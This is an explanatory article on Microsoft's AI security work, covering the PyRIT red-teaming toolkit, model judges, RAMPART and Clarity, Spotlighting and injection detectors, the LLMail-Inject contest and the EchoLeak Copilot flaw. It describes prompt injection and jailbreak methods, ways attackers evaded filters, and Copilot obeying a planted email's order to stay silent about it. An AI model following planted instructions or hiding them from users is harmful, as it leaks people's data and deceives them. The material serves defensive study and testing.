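Under Microsoft's published rules, the leaked system prompt was easy to rule out as a vulnerability. Running commands in a sandbox is also unremarkable if nothing gets out of it. The upload case is harder, because Microsoft restricted the files and Russell got round the restriction by encoding a file as text. Some researchers called this a failure to check input properly, which is an ordinary software bug. It would become a security breach only with a further step, such as a harmful file reaching another customer.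 Russell also says that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, refused the same methods. If so, Microsoft could probably make Copilot harder to manipulate, but that doesn't make leaking a system prompt dangerous.

BleepingComputer concluded that the two sides were defining "vulnerability" differently. The researchers mean a risk that someone should fix, while Microsoft means a broken security boundary. Microsoft has good reason not to treat a model's obedience to its instructions as a boundary, because it can't enforce that obedience. In a June 2026 post about AI memory, quoted by The Hacker News, the company wrote, "Prompting alone is not a reliable security boundary." A user who talks the model out of its instructions therefore hasn't broken a boundary. This view also fits Microsoft's zero-trust advice.

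The rule works less well when the user depends on the model's output itself. In Måløy's demonstration, Copilot was allowed to read the source files and write the report, and a permission check cannot detect that a figure has been halved.

Måløy reported the flaw on 6 March, according to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*, and Microsoft confirmed it on 31 March. Microsoft first blocked his original wording and later moved Copilot to a newer model. Måløy changed the instructions and got the attack working again, and he could still reproduce it when he published on 28 July. The Hacker News found no CVE (the public identifier for a known vulnerability) and no separate Microsoft advisory for the flaw.

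Customers install nothing when Microsoft repairs a cloud service, so without a CVE an administrator may never learn that last quarter's figures need checking. Microsoft does issue CVEs for Copilot. Johann Rehberger got CVE-2026-24299 for a chain of Copilot flaws, which he describes in *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* on his blog, Embrace The Red. PointGuard AI's *Three Copilot CVEs Land in One Patch Tuesday* reports that Microsoft published three more in May 2026, all critical, for flaws it had already fixed on its own servers. Those flaws let data out, whereas Måløy's attack changed data in place. That may explain why Microsoft treated his case differently, though it may simply have been waiting for a complete fix.

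Microsoft takes altered answers seriously elsewhere. Its security researchers found 31 companies hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons to make a reader's assistant remember the company as a trusted source and recommend it later. Microsoft called this AI Recommendation Poisoning and warned that users could get subtly biased advice on health, finance and security without knowing it. The severity table also has no rank for attacks that only bias advice.

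Researchers have an incentive to publish frightening reports, which bring attention and sometimes customers. *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), on the independent site Office 365 for IT Pros, says that overhyped reports have made its writer instinctively suspicious of them, but that one by Zenity Labs was sobering. Zenity copied a showcase customer-service agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio and showed that a malicious email could make it reply with customer data. The 2026 bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot excluded agents that users had designed insecurely, so reports about user-designed agents also raise the question of whether Microsoft or its customer made the mistake.

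### Harmful content

The reasons for treating harmful content separately from vulnerabilities are mostly practical. Two investigators can test whether one user got another user's email and will usually agree, but they may disagree about how bad a racist joke is, which depends on who asked for it and why. In 2024 Microsoft argued that Crescendo, a jailbreak spread over several turns of conversation, defeated content filtering but did not directly threaten other users' privacy or the system's security. Microsoft updated its software anyway, so it can fix a problem without counting it as a vulnerability.

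The security rule is designed around victims inside the system, so it fits harmful content poorly. Somebody who gets a model to explain how to make a weapon has crossed no boundary between accounts, and the people at risk may never have used the product. With self-harm, the user is the likely victim and may not be attacking anything. Dismissing that case because it affected only the user would make little sense, and Microsoft's content list allows MSRC to investigate it.

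But unlike a bug bar, the list doesn't assign severities, so it doesn't rank a report about suicide against one about swearing. Microsoft's promise to prioritize critical and important flaws doesn't apply to such reports, and the Copilot bounty doesn't pay for them. Microsoft may still respond quickly to the worst cases, but it has published no standard that outsiders can hold it to.

On 30 June 2026 Anthropic proposed a common framework, modelled on CVSS, for scoring the severity of jailbreaks, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*. Microsoft is helping to draft it, along with Amazon, Google and others. To fit Microsoft's 2024 view that a jailbreak has no severity of its own, the framework would have to score the same jailbreak differently in a chatbot that can only produce text and in an agent that can take actions.

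## February 2024: PyRIT, the open-source red-teaming toolkit

In February 2024 Microsoft released PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Toolkit), a set of software components for writing test messages, sending them to an AI system and judging the replies. Finding flaws in a chatbot takes a great many such messages. The AI Red Team began PyRIT in 2022 as separate scripts for particular jobs and added features as new jobs needed them.

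### Why testing by hand was too slow

In its launch post, Microsoft gave three reasons generative AI is harder to test than older software. Testers have to look for security flaws and harmful content at the same time. The same input can produce different outputs. And products vary widely in structure. Some are chat windows, some sit inside word processors, and some accept speech or pictures.

A team that tests eight kinds of harm with ten strategies, and tries each combination twenty times, has 1,600 replies to read. At a minute each, that takes nearly 27 hours for one version of one product, and the team has to start again when the developers change the system prompt.

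Counterfit, which attacks classifiers, did not suit this work, but others were already automating attacks on language models. In its post, Microsoft acknowledged PAIR, an academic method, and garak, an open-source scanner from Nvidia.

### How a test runs

Suppose a shop puts a made-up discount code in its assistant's system prompt and tells the assistant to keep it secret. The tester's objective is to get the assistant to reveal the code. A leak would harm nobody, and anyone can check whether it happened.

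The tester starts with a dataset, which holds objectives, prewritten prompts and templates with a blank for the request. PyRIT originally stored objectives and prompts as the same kind of item, but version 0.10.0 separated them. In an example from Microsoft's *Releases*, "Tell me an offensive joke" is an objective, and a sad story about a grandmother who used to tell such jokes is one prompt for reaching it. The separation makes it easier to try many prompts for one objective and to count success by objective as well as by attempt.

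A converter then changes the prompt before PyRIT sends it. It might translate the request, rephrase it, encode it with a simple cipher, or turn it into speech or a picture. Testers can stack converters, for example by translating a request into French and then recording it as audio. Some requests that a model refuses in plain English may succeed in another form.

The target is whatever receives the message, here the shop's assistant. PyRIT's target code handles dropped connections and passes along the earlier conversation. A target doesn't have to be a model. For indirect prompt injection, the tester can send a planted document to a storage account that the assistant will read later, as Microsoft explains in its architecture guide.

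Another component, which Microsoft first called an orchestrator and now calls an attack, runs the conversation. In the simplest kind, PyRIT sends one message and scores the reply. In a multi-turn attack, a second model receives the objective and writes an opening message to the shop's assistant. If the assistant declines, the second model receives the refusal and the score and uses them to write another message. This continues until the scorer reports success or the turns run out. PyRIT includes automated versions of several published jailbreaks that work this way, among them Microsoft's own Crescendo.

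The scorer checks whether the reply contains the code. Memory records every message, reply and score, including both the original prompt and the converted one. If a model did the converting, it might word the prompt differently next time, so the tester needs the saved version to reproduce the result.

In *PyRIT* (2024), Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues tested the toolkit on Gandalf, a public game from the security company Lakera in which a chatbot guards a password at ten levels of increasing difficulty. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write the attacks, and PyRIT extracted the passwords for levels one to four. The test shows that PyRIT's parts work together, but it is weaker evidence of how well PyRIT attacks, because the experiment had no human players or simpler scripts for comparison.

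### When a model is the judge

A PyRIT scorer evaluates a reply by returning either true or false, for whether the attack reached its objective, or a number for how harmful the reply is. According to Song (2026), in *Scoring Scorers*, the earliest scorers only searched for specific text, such as a password or the word "Sorry". A search for a shop's discount code misses it if the assistant spells it backwards, and an objective such as encouraging violence has no fixed text to search for.

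The team therefore used a language model as the judge. It receives the reply and either the objective or a scoring guide, and returns a verdict. At the first level of Gandalf, the chatbot gave its password with spaces between the letters. The judge recognised the password, which a plain text search would have missed.

But the judge's stated reason was that the reply "contains a clearly identified secret word", which is a weaker test than checking that the word is correct. If the shop's assistant invented a plausible discount code, a judge with the same instructions could record a leak that never happened. Song describes other errors the AI Red Team noticed in use. Judges flagged replies that were off topic or that sounded dangerous but were harmless, and they missed harmful material wrapped in disclaimers and polite language.

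Such mistakes distort the final count and can also hide real failures. A "true" verdict ends a multi-turn attack at once, so a false alarm on the second turn can stop an attack that would have succeeded on the fifth.

To measure the errors, the team and outside specialists spent months writing several hundred prompts and replies and grading them by hand. Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* compares judges with those human grades. The counts below are calculated from its percentages, which are consistent with a set of 395 replies, 191 of which people marked as successful attacks.

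| Judge | Real successes it found (of 191) | False alarms (of 204 failed attacks) | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 191 | 0 | 48% |
| GPT-4o, counting every reply that isn't a refusal | 183 | 58 | 61% |
| GPT-4o, deciding whether the attack met its objective | 134 | 17 | 38% |
| The same kind of judge in another configuration | 105 | 16 | 31% |

The measured success rate for the same replies therefore ranges from 31% to 61%, depending on the judge. The judge that counts every reply except refusals as a success finds nearly all the successes, while the judges that check replies against the objective raise fewer false alarms but miss more successes. Microsoft lists the same model and temperature (a setting for how much the model's output varies) for the last two rows, so the gap between them probably comes from the wording of the judge's instructions.

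A tester who knows a judge's error rates can correct for them. If *R* is the share of real successes that the judge finds and *F* is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts, then a true success rate *p* produces a reported rate *m* of

*m* = *pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*, so *p* = (*m* − *F*) / (*R* − *F*).

The correction is valid only if the new replies resemble the ones that people graded. The judge may misgrade a chemistry assistant's replies to weapons questions in ways that a general test set doesn't reveal.

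Judges that grade severity also do better on some subjects than others. In Microsoft's guide, a score of 0.8 or more on a standard measure of agreement counts as strong and anything under 0.6 as weak. GPT-4o's combined agreement with the human graders was 0.85 on violence but 0.49 on "exploits", where its grades were off by an average of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. An error that size is more than one step on a five-point scale, which makes it hard to tell a mild case from a moderate one.

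People disagree with each other too, so a judge doesn't need to be perfect to be useful. RAND, an American research institute, tested model-based graders against experts and found average errors of 9 to 25 percentage points. The best grader matched or beat a small pilot group of non-experts at a tiny fraction of the cost.

### Microsoft's evidence that PyRIT helps

The main evidence in the launch post is one exercise on a Copilot system. The team chose a category of harm, generated several thousand malicious prompts and used PyRIT to score the replies, in "hours instead of weeks". Siva Kumar called this efficiency gain PyRIT's biggest advantage so far.

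The claim is believable, since software can send and sort thousands of messages faster than people can. But Microsoft did not have a second group test the same Copilot by hand, so the "weeks" are an estimate. It also did not report how many of the flagged replies were real failures, or how many of those failures human testers had missed. Several thousand prompts could all expose the same weakness. By Song's account, the team had only anecdotal evidence at the time of the exercise about how well its judges performed.

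The later figures allow a rough estimate of what such an exercise produces. If 60 of 3,000 replies were real failures, the better of the two judges that ask about the objective would find about 42 of them and raise about 245 false alarms. A person would then read fewer than 300 replies instead of 3,000 but would miss about 18 failures. That works well for a first search but poorly for certifying a product as safe. There might well be fewer false alarms in a product that usually gives a flat refusal, because flat refusals are easy to classify.

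Microsoft itself claimed only that PyRIT points to likely trouble, which a security professional then explores while staying in control of the strategy. Speed matters a lot for this purpose. Lopez Munoz and colleagues report that their team had used PyRIT in more than 100 operations by 2024, which is good evidence that testers found it convenient. A count of distinct, confirmed flaws per hour, with and without the tool, would be better evidence of what it finds.

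### From toolkit to cloud service

PyRIT has since spread into Microsoft's commercial cloud and to other organisations. On 4 April 2025 Microsoft's *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025) announced a preview that built PyRIT into Azure AI Foundry, the company's platform for developing AI applications. Customers could use it to probe their own models and applications alongside Foundry's existing safety evaluations. That November Microsoft (2025) extended the service to cover the risks of agents, including leaks of sensitive data, prohibited actions, straying from the assigned task and prompt injection.

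Version 0.10.0 of PyRIT rewrote large parts of the toolkit and laid the groundwork for running scans from the command line. According to Rubinlake's *PyRIT*, a consultancy's review, version 1.0 was released in July 2026, and scripts and stored results from older versions need converting. The current feature list in Microsoft's *PyRIT* includes "scenarios", which are standard sets of tests that can cover hundreds of objectives. PyRIT began by automating red teaming, but the list now also includes CoPyRIT, a graphical interface for people who want to talk to the system under test themselves.

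PyRIT had about 1,500 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2024, and AppSec Santa, a site that reviews security tools, counted 3,400 stars and 117 contributors in 2026. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest rather than use. Outside Microsoft, Stanford researchers contributed attacks to PyRIT, and the data company Databricks includes it in BlackIce, a bundle of 14 AI security tools.

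Practitioners mostly praise PyRIT as a tool for experts. Alex Polyakov, chief executive of the security firm Adversa AI, told Help Net Security in 2024 that it was ideal for people who already knew AI security but might be too complex for beginners. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, repeated the complaint in *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026). It added that many models refuse to write attacks, so testers have to find one that will or work around the safeguards of one that won't.

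Its more serious objection concerns agents, which do damage through their actions, whereas PyRIT scores text. If the shop's assistant can issue refunds, it might announce a refund it never made, or not mention one it did. The alliance found that PyRIT could not observe which tools an agent had used, track the agent's internal state or test several agents working together. One weakness of the evaluation is that it uses component names from before the rewrite and says that PyRIT has no official library of attack patterns, although the current documentation describes datasets, jailbreak templates and ready-made scenarios. The gap on tool use matters more, and a month before the evaluation appeared, Microsoft had released software that addresses it.

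### RAMPART: turning a finding into a permanent test

Red teams usually write up the flaws they find, and the product's engineers fix them. Months later, somebody changes the system prompt or swaps in a newer model, and a flaw may return without anyone noticing. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity*, published on 20 May 2026, offers a remedy programmers have used for decades, which is to add a test for each bug they fix and have software run all the tests whenever someone changes the code.

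RAMPART (Risk Assessment & Measurement Platform for Agentic Red Teaming) applies this routine to agents. It is built on PyRIT and works through pytest, a common Python testing tool. For example, if a red team finds that a planted document can make an assistant send emails, an engineer writes a short piece of code, called an adapter, that connects the assistant to RAMPART. The test then plants such a document, asks the assistant for an ordinary summary of the quarterly reports, and checks whether it used its email tool. If it did, the test fails and the team can block the change.

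Checking the tool call avoids much of the trouble with model judges, because the assistant either called the email tool or it didn't, regardless of what it wrote in its reply. Microsoft's *Overview* also describes checks for text in the reply and for side effects on connected systems, and engineers can combine them. RAMPART also runs "probes", which test for behaviour the agent should show. These guard against fixes that make the agent safe but useless, such as refusing to open any document in order to resist planted instructions.

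A check on actions would miss the halved figures in Måløy's Copilot demonstration, so a test would have to compare the figures themselves. RAMPART also launched with only one type of attack, indirect prompt injection, though its labels cover nine kinds of harm.

Because an agent's behaviour varies, an engineer can run the same test many times and set a pass mark. Microsoft's example is ten runs with a pass mark of 80%. Under that rule, an assistant that obeys the planted instruction one time in ten passes the test 93% of the time, and one that obeys one time in five passes 68% of the time. Microsoft's *CI Integration* states the 80% rule but then contradicts it by saying that any unsafe run fails the whole group. Under the stricter rule, the assistant that obeys one time in ten would pass only 35% of the time.

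Even the stricter rule often misses rare failures. An assistant that obeys one planted instruction in a hundred would pass all ten runs about 90% of the time, and a team would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it fail at least once. The 80% threshold is only an example, but an engineer who copies it for an assistant that reads external email could approve a product that strangers can control.

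The bigger change is that, with RAMPART, the engineers who build the agent write and run the tests and treat a failure like any other bug. PyRIT is for security specialists who attack a finished product. The engineers know the product best and can test a new tool the day they add it. But they also choose the scenarios and the pass marks, and a team with a deadline has reason to choose easy ones. Microsoft presents RAMPART as a complement to dedicated red teaming, and the red team's independence is a good reason to keep both.

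A stored test also covers mainly what somebody has already found. A test containing only Måløy's original wording would have passed after Microsoft's first fix, although the flaw remained. Microsoft intends RAMPART to check fixes against variants, so the framework generates attack text. How well this works depends on how far the variants stray from the original. Microsoft published no figures on flaws that RAMPART had caught. It had used both RAMPART and Clarity internally before releasing them, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents*.

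### Clarity: questions before the code

Clarity, released the same day, deals with design mistakes. Microsoft says the most expensive safety failures it sees almost always go back to design decisions nobody questioned, such as giving an agent a tool without working out what could go wrong. By the time a red team finds the problem, the product is largely built, so fixing it is expensive.

Clarity is an AI program that questions a team about its plans. In Microsoft's example, a team wants to let several people edit a document at once. Clarity asks what happens when two of them change the same paragraph, and whether the team needs live editing or only needs to make sure nobody loses work. The two answers lead to different designs that fail in different ways. Several AI "thinkers" then look for possible failures from different angles, including security, human error and day-to-day operation,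 and the team sorts through the results.

The program saves the answers as plain text files next to the code, so colleagues can review them like any other change. If the team later rewrites its description of the problem, Clarity flags that the failure analysis may be out of date. For the shop, the files might record why the assistant can issue refunds, which alternatives the team rejected, and what limit it set on the amount.

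Microsoft released no evidence that teams using Clarity build safer products. Such evidence would be hard to collect, because a design mistake that a team avoids leaves no incident to count. The thinkers may also share blind spots if they all run on the same model. The written record is still useful, because a red team that arrives months later can read what the designers assumed and start by attacking those assumptions.

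## March 2024 to 2025: marking and detecting instructions hidden in data

RAMPART's first release tests only for indirect prompt injection, which Microsoft had by then spent more than two years trying to contain. Microsoft's researchers first changed how outside text is presented to a model, then built detectors for instructions hidden in that text. In 2025, an attack exploiting a flaw in Copilot got past Copilot's detector.

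### Why a model cannot tell instructions from data

A model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and nothing attached to a token reliably identifies who wrote it.

The same sentence can be a legitimate request or an attack, depending on where it comes from. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request to transfer fifty dollars to a certain account, which is harmless if the account holder types it and an attack if it appears in a document. The confusion can also arise without an attacker. If a colleague emails "Please send the signed contract by Friday", an AI assistant might send the contract itself, even though the request was meant for a person.

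Hines and colleagues at Microsoft compare the problem to early telephone networks, which carried control signals on the same line as voices. Callers who imitated the control tones made free long-distance calls. Phone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate network, but there is no straightforward way to do the same with current language models. The researchers therefore chose a weaker remedy, making outside text look different from everything else the model reads.

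### Spotlighting

They called the remedy Spotlighting. The application alters the outside text before the model sees it, and the system prompt explains the alteration and tells the model not to obey anything written that way. There are three variants:

| Variant | What the software does | "The meeting is on Tuesday." becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | Puts a marker at each end of the text | `<<The meeting is on Tuesday.>>` |
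| Datamarking | Puts a marker between the words | `The^meeting^is^on^Tuesday.` |
| Encoding | Rewrites the text in a standard code, here base64 | `VGhlIG1lZXRpbmcgaXMgb24gVHVlc2RheS4=` |

A capable model can still read and summarise the base64 message without help, but no part of the message looks like an ordinary instruction.

To test the variants, Hines and colleagues generated 1,000 documents, each with a hidden instruction to abandon the task and reply with one particular word. They counted an attack as successful only if it took over the whole reply, so a summary that mentioned the instruction in passing did not count. They tested three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and the older text-davinci-003), mainly on summarising documents and answering questions about them.

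Without a defence, the attack worked on GPT-3.5-Turbo 50% to 60% of the time in summarisation. Telling the model to ignore instructions in the document barely helped, and delimiting cut the success rate by about half. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% in summarisation and 8.0% in question answering. Datamarking also reduced the rate for text-davinci-003 from about 40% to zero, and the rate for GPT-4 in question answering to 1.0%. Encoding worked best, reducing the rate for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 0.0% in summarisation and 1.8% in question answering.

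The researchers also measured how the defenses affected performance on four standard language tests. Datamarking did no measurable harm to GPT-3.5-Turbo. With encoding, GPT-4 did about as well as before on most of the tests, but GPT-3.5-Turbo did much worse because it made mistakes when decoding. Hines and colleagues recommend at least datamarking, and encoding only for the most capable models. They advise against delimiting because an attacker who learns the marker can write it into the email to make the document appear to end early.

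The paper's summary says that Spotlighting cuts attack success from above 50% to below 2% with minimal effect on the task. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the variant that cut attack success below 2% also damaged the model's performance on the task, and the variant that did no such damage left attack success at 3.1% to 8.0%. Microsoft repeated the summary's claim when it added Spotlighting to a product.

Spotlighting is stronger if the marker changes with every request, because an attacker who has seen the system prompt then learns only an outdated marker. Picking *k* characters at random from a set of *N* gives *N*^*k* possible markers, or about 34 million for five characters from 32 keyboard symbols. Hines and colleagues also suggest putting markers at random places, since text written without spaces would otherwise escape marking. For encoding, they warn against simple letter-swapping codes such as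 ROT13, because an attacker can write text that becomes an instruction once encoded. Microsoft's July 2025 guidance still gave ROT13 as an example of a suitable code.

The test was easy, since every attack was a variation on the same request for a single word and nobody had written the attacks to beat Spotlighting. Google's researchers later tried a version on Gemini, and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) concluded that it works mainly by breaking up the tokens of trigger phrases. If so, the model may be failing to recognise a familiar trigger, and has not learned who wrote the text. This explanation may not fit both versions, because Google put its markers every eight characters, which splits words, whereas Hines and colleagues mostly marked the gaps between words. Hines and colleagues admit that they don't clearly understand why the method works.

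### Prompt Shields and TaskTracker

Microsoft trained Prompt Shields, its filter for incoming text, on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating it. When Prompt Shields flags text, the application has to block it or take another defensive step. A company can also send the alerts to Microsoft Defender so its security staff can see them alongside other warnings.

Microsoft later added Spotlighting to the same service as a public preview, and said the feature would detect suspicious instructions as well as transform text. The 2024 technique changes the appearance of outside text but doesn't detect attacks.

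A classifier that sees only the text can't know what the user asked for, so it has no good way to judge the fifty-dollar transfer. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, looked inside the model instead. As a model reads, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers reasoned that if a document changes the task the model is about to carry out, the activations should change too. Their system, TaskTracker, records the activations *A* after the model has read the user's request alone, records them again after it has read the request and the document together, and takes the difference:

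Δ = *A*(request + document) − *A*(request)

A simple classifier then uses Δ to detect whether the document contained an instruction. This check takes little compute because the main model doesn't have to generate any text.

Abdelnabi and colleagues built more than 500,000 examples by pairing questions with passages of text and hiding extra tasks in some of the passages. They trained the classifier only on harmless extra tasks, such as trivia questions, then tested it on jailbreaks, malicious requests and coding tasks, none of which appeared in its training data.

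The researchers reported an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of at least 0.99 on each of six models. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen poisoned example than to a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would score 0.5. AUC is not the percentage of correct verdicts. On the researchers' own test set, TaskTracker scored 0.996 and Prompt Shields 0.988. On a harder private collection of about 13,000 examples, with longer documents, more languages and subtler wording, TaskTracker fell to 0.934, while Prompt Shields, which had trained on similar material, scored 0.959. Retraining TaskTracker on that material raised its score to 0.989.

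One experiment suggests that TaskTracker does more than spot suspicious words. The researchers tested it on passages that posed the same questions either as orders to the model or as part of the prose ("you may be wondering: what's the capital of France?"). In a small Phi-3 model, the detector scored 0.58 using an early layer, little better than chance, and 0.997 using a later one. The later layers seem to reflect how the model interprets a sentence, although the researchers could not say exactly what the activations capture.

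Abdelnabi and colleagues also tried two ways of disguising an instruction from TaskTracker, and it flagged both. The test was small and run by the people who built the defence, who were already preparing a public contest to find out more. TaskTracker also needs access to a model's activations, which most customers who rent a model don't have. They suggest running a second model as a stand-in, but it may not respond to an instruction the way the main model does.

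### Why rare attacks cause many false alarms

Suppose a company receives 1,000,000 emails, of which 10 are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of malicious emails and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones. It will catch about 10 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms:

0.99 × 10 ≈ 10  and  0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000

The detector classifies 99.9% of the emails correctly, yet only about 1% of its alerts are real attacks. If the company blocks every flagged email, its assistant misses 1,000 legitimate messages. If staff spend two minutes on each alert, they need more than 33 hours to find 10 attacks. TaskTracker's test set was half poisoned and half clean, so its score is weak evidence of how well a detector would work in a mailbox where nearly every email is legitimate.

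### LLMail-Inject

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest that let outsiders attack these defences knowing how they worked. The target was a simulated assistant that read emails for an imaginary user. Contestants each wrote an email intended to make the assistant send a message the user had not asked for. A winning email had to appear in the assistant's search results, avoid detection and trigger the email tool with the right recipient and content. In the fourth level, the content was a profit forecast from someone else's email, so the attack had to steal information.

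The organisers told contestants how each defence worked and, after every attempt, which steps had succeeded. There was no penalty for failed attempts. The defences were Spotlighting, Prompt Shields, TaskTracker, a language model prompted to judge whether an email was an attack, and a combination of all four. The assistants ran on Microsoft's Phi-3-medium or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

The main round ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and drew 370,724 submissions. A second round that spring, against improved defences, brought the total to 461,640 submissions from 839 participants. About 208,000 of the submissions were distinct.

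Fewer than 1% of the submissions in the main round succeeded, which sounds reassuring until one counts by team instead of by attempt.

| Defence | Teams that beat it | Average tries before a team's first success | Attacks it caught, main round | Attacks it caught, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields | 60% | 89 | 60% | 43% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | not given | not applicable | not applicable |
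| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 76% | 90% |
| Model as judge | 32% | 506 | 99% | 97% |
| All together | 17% | not given | 99.8% | not given |

The team figures are for the data-theft level with GPT-4o-mini. The averages cover all levels and vary widely between teams. For the last two columns, the organisers reran the original versions of the detectors, and the main judge prompt, on emails that had made the assistant call its email tool. An updated Prompt Shields did a little better but also caught fewer than half of the second round's attacks.

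Microsoft's commercial filter was the weakest of the detectors, a result that Microsoft researchers helped publish. They explain that real work emails are full of instructions and many of the best attacks read like ordinary requests from a colleague, so a classifier can't easily tell them apart from the text alone.

Avoiding detection made attacks weaker. Of the roughly 180,000 emails that escaped detection in the main round, about 4% got the assistant to use its email tool, compared with about 19% of the 183,000 that a defence caught. An attacker who tones down an instruction to get past the filter also makes the model less likely to follow it.

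Combining the four defences helped, but less than it would have if they had failed independently. The chance of beating all of them would then have been 0.60 × 0.53 × 0.44 × 0.32, or about 4.5%, but the actual rate was 17%. One reason may be that teams skilled enough to beat one defence tend to beat the others, although different teams also chose to attack different defences.

In the second round, nobody beat the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini. This was the contest's best result for defenders, but it is hard to interpret. The organisers changed the filters, the judge's instructions and the system prompt together, and also added a blocklist of earlier attacks and close paraphrases of them, so they can't tell which change mattered. The round also lasted only five weeks and left out the data-theft level.

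The defences also flagged harmless emails. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran them on 1,000 real emails from a public collection of staff mail from Enron, the collapsed energy company. The judge flagged 5% of them, which would mean about 50,000 false alarms in the million-email example. All the defences together flagged 10%. Prompt Shields flagged none, although a sample of 1,000 can't rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 0.3%.

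Newer models resist the contest's emails better, but not fully. When the organisers replayed the collected attacks, 58% worked on GPT-4o and about 23% on GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. On Meta's SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, 32% worked, though attacks had succeeded less than 5% of the time in earlier tests. The organisers then had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks from a list of the contest's techniques, without refining them. Of these, 18% worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% on GPT-5.2.

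### EchoLeak

While the contest was running, the security firm Aim Security was attacking Microsoft 365 Copilot, which companies already relied on. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), the zero-click flaw in Copilot, let an outsider obtain internal data by sending an employee one email. The data leaked when the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question. According to Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, the attack could leak anything in the model's context, including the chat history and files that Copilot had fetched.

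*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study from George Washington University, traces how each of Copilot's several defences failed. Microsoft's injection classifier missed the email because it read like a normal request to its human recipient, the same disguise that worked in LLMail-Inject. A filter that strips outside links from Copilot's answers did not recognise every way of writing a link. A browser rule that blocks content from unapproved sites made an exception for a Microsoft service that the attackers could use to pass the data on.

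Copilot also followed an instruction not to mention the email, so the victim had little chance of noticing. Reddy and Gujral point out that Copilot did not need to mix an outsider's email with internal files. Microsoft's fix reportedly included an option to keep external messages out of Copilot in some settings, which would make its answers less complete.

According to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Aim studied Copilot for about three months and reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May and had solved them by the time Aim published in June. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, called five months "on the (very) high side" and said part of the delay was because the problem was new to Microsoft's teams.

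Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database lists it at 7.5 (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026). Microsoft said that no customers were affected. Nobody has published evidence to the contrary, though only Microsoft can check its logs.

EchoLeak was new because it could steal data without the victim clicking anything. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw that could also leak data through an emailed attack, but only if the victim clicked a link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024. Reddy and Gujral overstate a little when they call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a working AI product, since the earlier flaw could also leak data and EchoLeak was a researchers' demonstration.

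ChatGPT's Deep Research tool had a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, which could make it read a user's Gmail and pass on the contents. OpenAI fixed it in 2025. Gruss told Goldman that fixing such flaws would take either a new design or mandatory controls around the model.

### Layers and adaptive attackers

In July 2025, a month after EchoLeak became public, MSRC explained how Microsoft's defences work together. Careful system prompts and Spotlighting reduce the chance that a model follows a planted instruction, and Prompt Shields is designed to detect such instructions. Other controls limit the damage when these defences fail. Permissions and sensitivity labels restrict what Copilot can read, Copilot can't produce certain links and images that could leak data, and some actions need a person's approval. In Outlook, for example, Copilot can draft an email but the user has to send it.

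Microsoft divides these controls into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to work, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. It prefers deterministic controls. Microsoft says that reliably detecting every injection is still an unsolved research problem, so its approach "does not rely on our ability to block all prompt injections".

In EchoLeak, the link filter and the browser rule both failed because neither covered every way for data to leave. Deterministic defenses like these can fully close one route and do nothing about another. Microsoft said it now looks for variants whenever it fixes a reported flaw, but someone still has to think of them. Requiring a person's approval doesn't depend on anticipating the route, but it slows the work down and protects users only if they read what they approve.

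*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) strengthened the case against relying on filters. It found that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and keeps revising the attack until it works. A defence that stops a fixed set of attacks, like the 1,000 documents in the Spotlighting experiment, may therefore do much worse against an adaptive attacker. LLMail-Inject supports this, at least for single defences.

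Microsoft's July post predates the study but had already conceded its main point by presenting the filters as layers of defense, not guarantees. The study is a stronger argument against installing Prompt Shields and treating the problem as solved.

Microsoft's more demanding goal for its layered design was that a successful injection should cause customers no security harm. That same October, it disclosed another Copilot flaw that could leak data, CVE-2025-59252. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists it as command injection with a score of 9.3, the same as EchoLeak's, and reports no exploitation. In its July post, Microsoft had cited research on stronger guarantees, including FIDES, which uses information-flow control to limit what an agent may do after reading untrusted data.

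## April to June 2024: the Crescendo and Skeleton Key jailbreaks

In the two jailbreaks that Microsoft published between April and June 2024, Crescendo and Skeleton Key, the attacker was the user, not an outsider targeting the user as in EchoLeak. Microsoft explained both with the same idea. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes a jailbreak as an attempt to narrow the gap between what a model can do and what it is willing to do.

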